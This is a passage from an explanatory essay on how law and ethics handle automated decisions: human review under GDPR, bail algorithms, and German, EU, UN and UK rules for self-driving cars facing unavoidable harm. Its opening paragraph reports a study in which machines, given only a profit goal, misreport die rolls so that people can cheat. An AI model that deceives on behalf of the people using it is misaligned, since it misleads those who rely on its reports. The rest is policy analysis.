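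Letting people express a preference through a machine may also make them behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), a study in Nature, Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine that did the reporting, about three quarters were. Others only set a goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which meant they could get it to cheat without telling it to. Only 12 to 16 percent of them were honest.

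The ethical knob closely resembles the control that produced the most cheating, though the size of the effect may differ because a lie about a die roll is far less serious than a pedestrian's death. A passenger can turn the knob towards "egoist" without ever having to say that the car should run someone over to spare the passenger a small risk. If designers offer such a setting, they could at least make the passenger read what it will do in a few specific cases.

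### Human review of decisions about people

Software can also leave the final judgement to a person. European law partly requires this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

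European data protection authorities say that a decision can still be "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve". To avoid this, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A German credit agency had calculated a woman's score, and a bank had then refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Amsterdam, an official made the final decision about each welfare application. On this reading, whether the article applied would also have depended on how strongly the city relied on Smart Check's flags and whether an investigation affects an applicant significantly enough.

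Human review is supposed to let people correct the software's mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's risk score. When they overruled it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to overrule. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the score left out and to react less to dramatic events.

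The average judge in that study therefore made decisions less accurate by overruling, but a ban on overruling would also have lost the contribution of the best judges. A court could try to give more discretion to the judges who use it well, but it would first need to measure their performance. That would require deciding which mistakes count, which brings back the problem of choosing a target.

People also overrule software for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, compares sentences in Virginia before and after judges began to see risk scores. The state's legislature hoped to keep the least risky 25 percent of certain non-violent offenders out of prison. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending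 fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges consider young people less to blame for their crimes. This leniency is an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but if the aim includes fair punishment, the judges were supplying a moral judgement that the score had left out.

Sometimes the reviewers hardly respond to the software. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the Dane County bail trial in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) and found that showing the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it classed as risky. The judge's decisions often differed from the recommendation when the judge hadn't seen it, so seeing the score could have changed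 many of them.

Human review keeps the judgement about what to do in each case out of the software. But the reviewer still sees a score whose target somebody chose, and often sees only the cases that a threshold has selected. Reviewers also have different values, so the variation between strict and lenient judges returns. Review is most useful when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks and enough time to use it.

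### Why nobody can review a crash as it happens

A crash leaves the person in the car no time to decide. In simulations by Esquer and colleagues, a car travelling towards a stationary car at 60 km/h had to begin braking at least 1.09 seconds before impact, or steering at least 1.01 seconds before. For a pedestrian a quarter of the way across the car's front, at 50 km/h, the limits were 0.95 seconds for braking and 0.81 seconds for steering. An attentive driver often needs more than a second to react to something unexpected, and a passenger who has been reading would need longer.

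Suppose a passenger or a remote worker could understand the situation and respond in 1.5 seconds, which is very optimistic. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost 21 metres in that time, although it needed only 13.2 metres to stop, so waiting for an answer would use up the distance that could have prevented the crash. If the car braked while it waited, as it obviously should, it would have followed its own rule before the person replied.

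Remote workers can still help a car that has stopped safely because its software can't interpret what is in front of it, though they can also make mistakes, as the Austin school bus case shows. For emergencies, people can only set the rule for braking and swerving beforehand, or examine the recording afterwards and change the rule for the next car.

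## What the law requires of automated vehicles when harm is unavoidable

Germany and the European Union limit the rules people may give a car for emergencies. The German law grew out of the work of an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Rules 7 to 9 deal with unavoidable harm.

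Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if this prevents injury to a person. Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The Ethics Commission thought that the right decision depends on the particular situation, including how the people in it behave, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It gave the example of a driver who kills one person to save several others, who acts unlawfully under German law but whom a court, considering the circumstances afterwards, may not find culpable. A programmer would have to turn that judgement about one driver into a general rule in advance.

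Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

### Offsetting victims and reducing injuries

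The second and third parts of rule 9 seem to conflict. A car that kills one person to save five reduces the number of deaths, but it also appears to offset one victim against five others.

The ban on offsetting has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects and violate their human dignity, however many people it saved.

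The Ethics Commission's answer depends on when the decision is made. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk to the same extent, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including that of the people it will later sacrifice. The Commission compared this to vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify in advance.

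This argument works only if the benefit is shared. Suppose half of a city's million people travel by car and the other half only walk, and that five people in each half die every year in emergencies of this kind. A rule that always saves the larger group might reduce the deaths to one car user and six walkers, because cars often carry several people. Total deaths would fall from ten to seven, but a walker's yearly risk would rise from 10 to 12 in a million, so the walkers would have no reason of their own to accept the rule.

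By the time the emergency happens, the car's sensors have picked out particular people, and software that steers towards one of them to spare five does much the same thing as the pilot who shoots down the plane. The Ethics Commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but thought the answer might be different if all of them were already in immediate danger. On that view, a car bound to hit one of two groups in the road could choose the smaller group, but it couldn't swerve onto the pavement. The members did not fully agree about this and recommended further study.

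### The German statute and the EU clauses

Since 2021, section 1e(2) of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required autonomous vehicles to have a crash-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of the threatened interests and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight lives by personal characteristics.

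The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets similar rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for cars that park themselves. Annex II requires these vehicles to brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risks to their occupants and other road users. Where a risk to human life is unavoidable, clause 2.1.1.1 forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". Under clause 2.1.1.2, the vehicle must not put the lives of people inside it above those of people outside.

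| | Personal characteristics | Numbers of people | People inside and outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, 2017 | No distinctions | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | People who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e(2) | No weighting | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| EU regulation, Annex II | No weighting | No specific rule | Outsiders' lives must not rank below occupants' lives |

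Clause 2.1.1.2 would forbid the egoistic setting of the "ethical knob", which sacrifices a pedestrian to save the passenger. It would also forbid a planner that considers only the occupants' risk. But it wouldn't prevent a manufacturer from putting pedestrians' lives first, so it would be compatible with John Harris's proposal that a car should risk its own occupants rather than choose which bystanders to kill. The car must still try to minimise the risk to its occupants, however.

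These clauses remain in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed other parts of the regulation in March 2026, mainly to prepare for larger numbers of self-parking cars. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The new rules limit self-parking cars to 30 km/h and require them to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. At 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 7.84 m/s² stops in about 4.4 metres, so regulators can reasonably require a car to avoid dilemmas in a car park, but not on a fast road.

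### Whether a car may protect a frail pedestrian

Clause 2.1.2 of the EU regulation recommends that a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash take account of road users' vulnerability. This may conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, since age or health makes some people vulnerable.

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, and the impact would have a 10 percent chance of killing a sturdy adult or a 30 percent chance of killing a frail old man. A car programmed to minimise expected deaths would hit the adult. This rule gives the two lives equal weight, because it counts a 1 percent risk of death as equally bad for either person, but the choice still depends on a personal characteristic. A manufacturer could argue that the car was predicting injuries and not weighting people, while the adult's family could reply that it hit him because he was young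 and healthy.

The regulation doesn't define "personal characteristics", but there are good reasons to read the vulnerability clause more narrowly, as referring to how people travel. Elsewhere the European Commission gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. The German Ethics Commission also listed physical constitution among the forbidden grounds. On this reading, a car may take into account that a pedestrian isn't protected by a vehicle, as the Munich planner does, but must treat the two pedestrians alike.

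Even this distinction is unclear for wheelchair users, whom the regulation includes among the road users a car has to detect. A wheelchair is a way of travelling, and its user may be more likely to be seriously injured, but using one is also closely connected with disability. An engineer who gives wheelchair users their own injury curve could be following the vulnerability clause or breaking the ban.

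The problem is much smaller in ordinary driving, because the ban applies only when a risk to human life is unavoidable. A car that slows down more for someone with a walking frame delays its passengers by a few seconds and need not endanger anyone else. The ban does not prevent this, and the pedestrian's vulnerability is a good reason to do it.

### Turning the rules into a procedure

An engineer has to decide in what order the car should apply these requirements. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) combines requirements from research, standards, draft regulations and guidelines into a five-step decision model for hazardous situations. The model puts the steps in a fixed order and links each one to the ethical principles behind it. The paper also lists value-laden terms that need more precise definitions before engineers can put them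 into software.

The EU clauses alone can illustrate how such a sequence works. The following version is a simple reading of those clauses, not the published model's own five steps:

1. Look for a way to brake or steer that avoids the collision.
2. If there is none, choose damage to property over injury to people.
3. If every option endangers someone, estimate each person's risk without using personal characteristics, but allow for whether they are on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle.
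4. Compare the options without giving the occupants' lives priority.

Suppose a car can't stop in time. It can hit an empty parked car without hurting anyone, brake towards a cyclist who would have a 10 percent chance of dying, or swerve towards two pedestrians who would each have a 6 percent chance. The second step selects the parked car. If the parked car weren't there, the car would reach the fourth step with two options left, and the clauses wouldn't determine which to choose. Braking towards the cyclist has the lower total risk, 10 percent rather than 12, but swerving towards the pedestrians exposes no individual to more than a 6 percent risk. Both choices ignore personal characteristics and give the occupants no priority.

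The duty to minimise risks may favour braking, but the regulation doesn't specify whether to minimise the total risk or the risk to whoever is worst off. The number of people in a group is not a characteristic of any of them, so the ban on weighting personal characteristics neither requires a car to count them nor forbids it. A manufacturer therefore has to add a fifth step of its own, and two manufacturers could plausibly claim to follow the law with different steps.

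The second step also needs a more precise definition, because somebody has to decide how small a risk must be before the car may ignore it. Almost any manoeuvre carries some tiny risk to a person. If human life took strict priority over property, a car would have to wreck a row of parked vehicles to spare its passenger a one-in-a-billion chance of injury.

### People who cause the danger

The German and EU rules also leave out fault. The Japanese *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, published by the traffic-safety research association IATSS, take it into account. In one example, a pedestrian suddenly dashes in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake and hit that pedestrian, swerve into a guardrail or wall and endanger its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger someone standing there. The guidelines give priority to the occupant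 and the person on the pavement, since neither took the risk, and conclude that the system's creator should not be criminally responsible if the pedestrian who ran out dies.

This resembles the responsibility principle in the Munich planner, which gives somewhat less weight to people who create danger. Conduct isn't a personal characteristic in the way age is, so the EU ban probably doesn't rule out considering it. The clause on people outside the car might be harder to satisfy. A manufacturer that protects the occupant in this example would have to show that it did so because the pedestrian ran out, not because the occupant was in the car.

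A rule that considers fault is also hard to combine with a ban on considering age. The nine-year-old who ran into the road in Santa Monica created a danger, but few people would hold her as responsible as a reckless adult who did the same. A car can make that distinction only if it takes her age into account. If the law forbids this, the car must either ignore fault or apply the adult standard to children. This is a good argument for ignoring fault, at least when the car is choosing between pedestrians.

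### The careful-driver standard

On 24 June 2026 the UN body that coordinates vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The first, Global Technical Regulation 26, does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. Each country in the treaty it falls under is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, but may decide that it can't (NHTSA, 2026, *Notice and Request for Comment*).

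The second, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

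Both versions set a general standard of safety. The draft required a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, criticised this phrase because nobody has defined how such a driver performs. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, so even its very low injury rate doesn't directly show that they meet the standard.

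Proposed guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they could compare their system with a model of a reference driver, check whether it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine several approaches. The proposal gives none of these methods priority. UN negotiators may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

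The verdict on a crash could depend on whether the car is compared with a reference driver or assessed on its behaviour. Waymo in effect used a reference driver when it compared its car's braking in the Santa Monica crash with an attentive person's. That comparison favoured the car, but an assessment of behaviour would also cover whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

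The standard gives little help with dilemmas. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, quotes two relevant requirements. A system's driving must not cause a collision, and when the system can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". Neither requirement sets a rule for choosing between victims, and the proposed guidance on careful drivers concerns how to measure safety. If a car had to either hit a wall and injure its passenger or hit and injure a cyclist, the duty to mitigate severity would favour the less serious injury. It wouldn't help if the two injuries were equally serious, or if one was worse but less likely.

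Asking what a careful human driver would do doesn't help much here either, because that driver would probably brake and might swerve by reflex, while a programmer has to choose a rule in advance.

Manufacturers could also meet a general safety standard while moving risk from one group to another. Suppose careful human drivers would cause 20 serious injuries over a certain distance, 10 to people in cars and 10 to pedestrians and cyclists. One automated system would cause 7 injuries to people in cars and 8 to pedestrians and cyclists, and a second would cause 3 and 12. Both systems would pass if regulators looked only at the total, which falls to 15, but the second would injure more pedestrians and cyclists than the human drivers would.

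The EU regulation's definition of an unreasonable risk has this weakness, because it refers to the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users compared with a manually driven vehicle. Clause 2.1.1.2 may correct it, because the second system could have reached its figures by ranking pedestrians' lives below those of its occupants. But an authority would have to establish that this was the reason, since poor detection of cyclists could also lead to different injury totals.

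### Countries without a rule for dilemmas

Britain's standard is nearly the same. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain.

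The Act has no equivalent of the EU ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. It defines a vehicle as travelling safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", so officials have to decide what is acceptable. They could use the safety principles to require a fair distribution of risk, but the Act doesn't oblige them to. Without that requirement, the system that injures 12 pedestrians and cyclists in the example above could satisfy both of the Act's aims.

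Australia's National Transport Commission, which developed proposals for a national law on automated vehicles, declined to regulate choices between victims. In practice, this leaves the choice with the manufacturer, subject to the general law on negligence and discrimination. That may do little harm if dilemmas are as rare as many engineers expect, and it avoids fixing a rule in law before anybody has much experience of these crashes. But people outside the car have no say in what the manufacturer decides, and may not be able to find out what it decided.

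American regulators have moved in a similar direction. NHTSA included ethical considerations in its 2016 policy on automated vehicles but dropped them a year later. In July 2026 it began to update its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chapters NHTSA is considering include safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, but none is specifically about choosing between people in danger.

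### Equal treatment as a moral choice

The German and EU bans are arguably a way to keep moral judgement out of the software. Current systems can't reliably detect a pedestrian's age, so a manufacturer can comply with the part of the ban that covers age by doing nothing. An engineer who has never thought about whether a child's life should count for more than a pensioner's will probably write software that complies.

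As sensors improve, cars will be able to recognise children, and engineers should let them use that information to slow down when a child is standing at the kerb. The ban will then require engineers to stop the same information from affecting the car's choice between two people when it can't save both. Equal treatment will then clearly be a rule rather than the absence of one. Lawmakers have considered the question and chosen equality, although many people hold a different view, as the survey preference for sparing the young suggests.

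The ban is defensible because it protects people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, and it removes any reason to collect sensitive data about everybody on the street for use in emergencies. Its drawback is that a rule favouring the young would save more years of life. Anyone who thinks those years matter more than equal standing can read the clause, see that it conflicts with their view, and campaign to change it, which they couldn't do with a weight inside a company's cost function.

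The ban is easiest to enforce when engineers write the weights by hand. EU manufacturers have to describe their software's architecture and how they determined its logic, so an approval authority can look for a term that depends on age or disability. A learned planner may contain no such term. If it has learned from human drivers to yield less often to some pedestrians because of their race, the bias is in the network's many internal numbers. The clause covers only unavoidable risks to life, so it wouldn't apply to a car that was slower to yield at a crossing, although other discrimination laws might.

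In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN's experts examine systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its presentation, Japan noted that outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. An authority could test a model from the outside by simulating the same emergency many times, replacing an adult with a child or an older person, and checking whether the car's response changes. But a child is also shorter and lighter than an adult, so the car might respond differently because it predicts a different injury. The authority would then have to decide whether the ban on weighting also forbids responses based on predicted injury.
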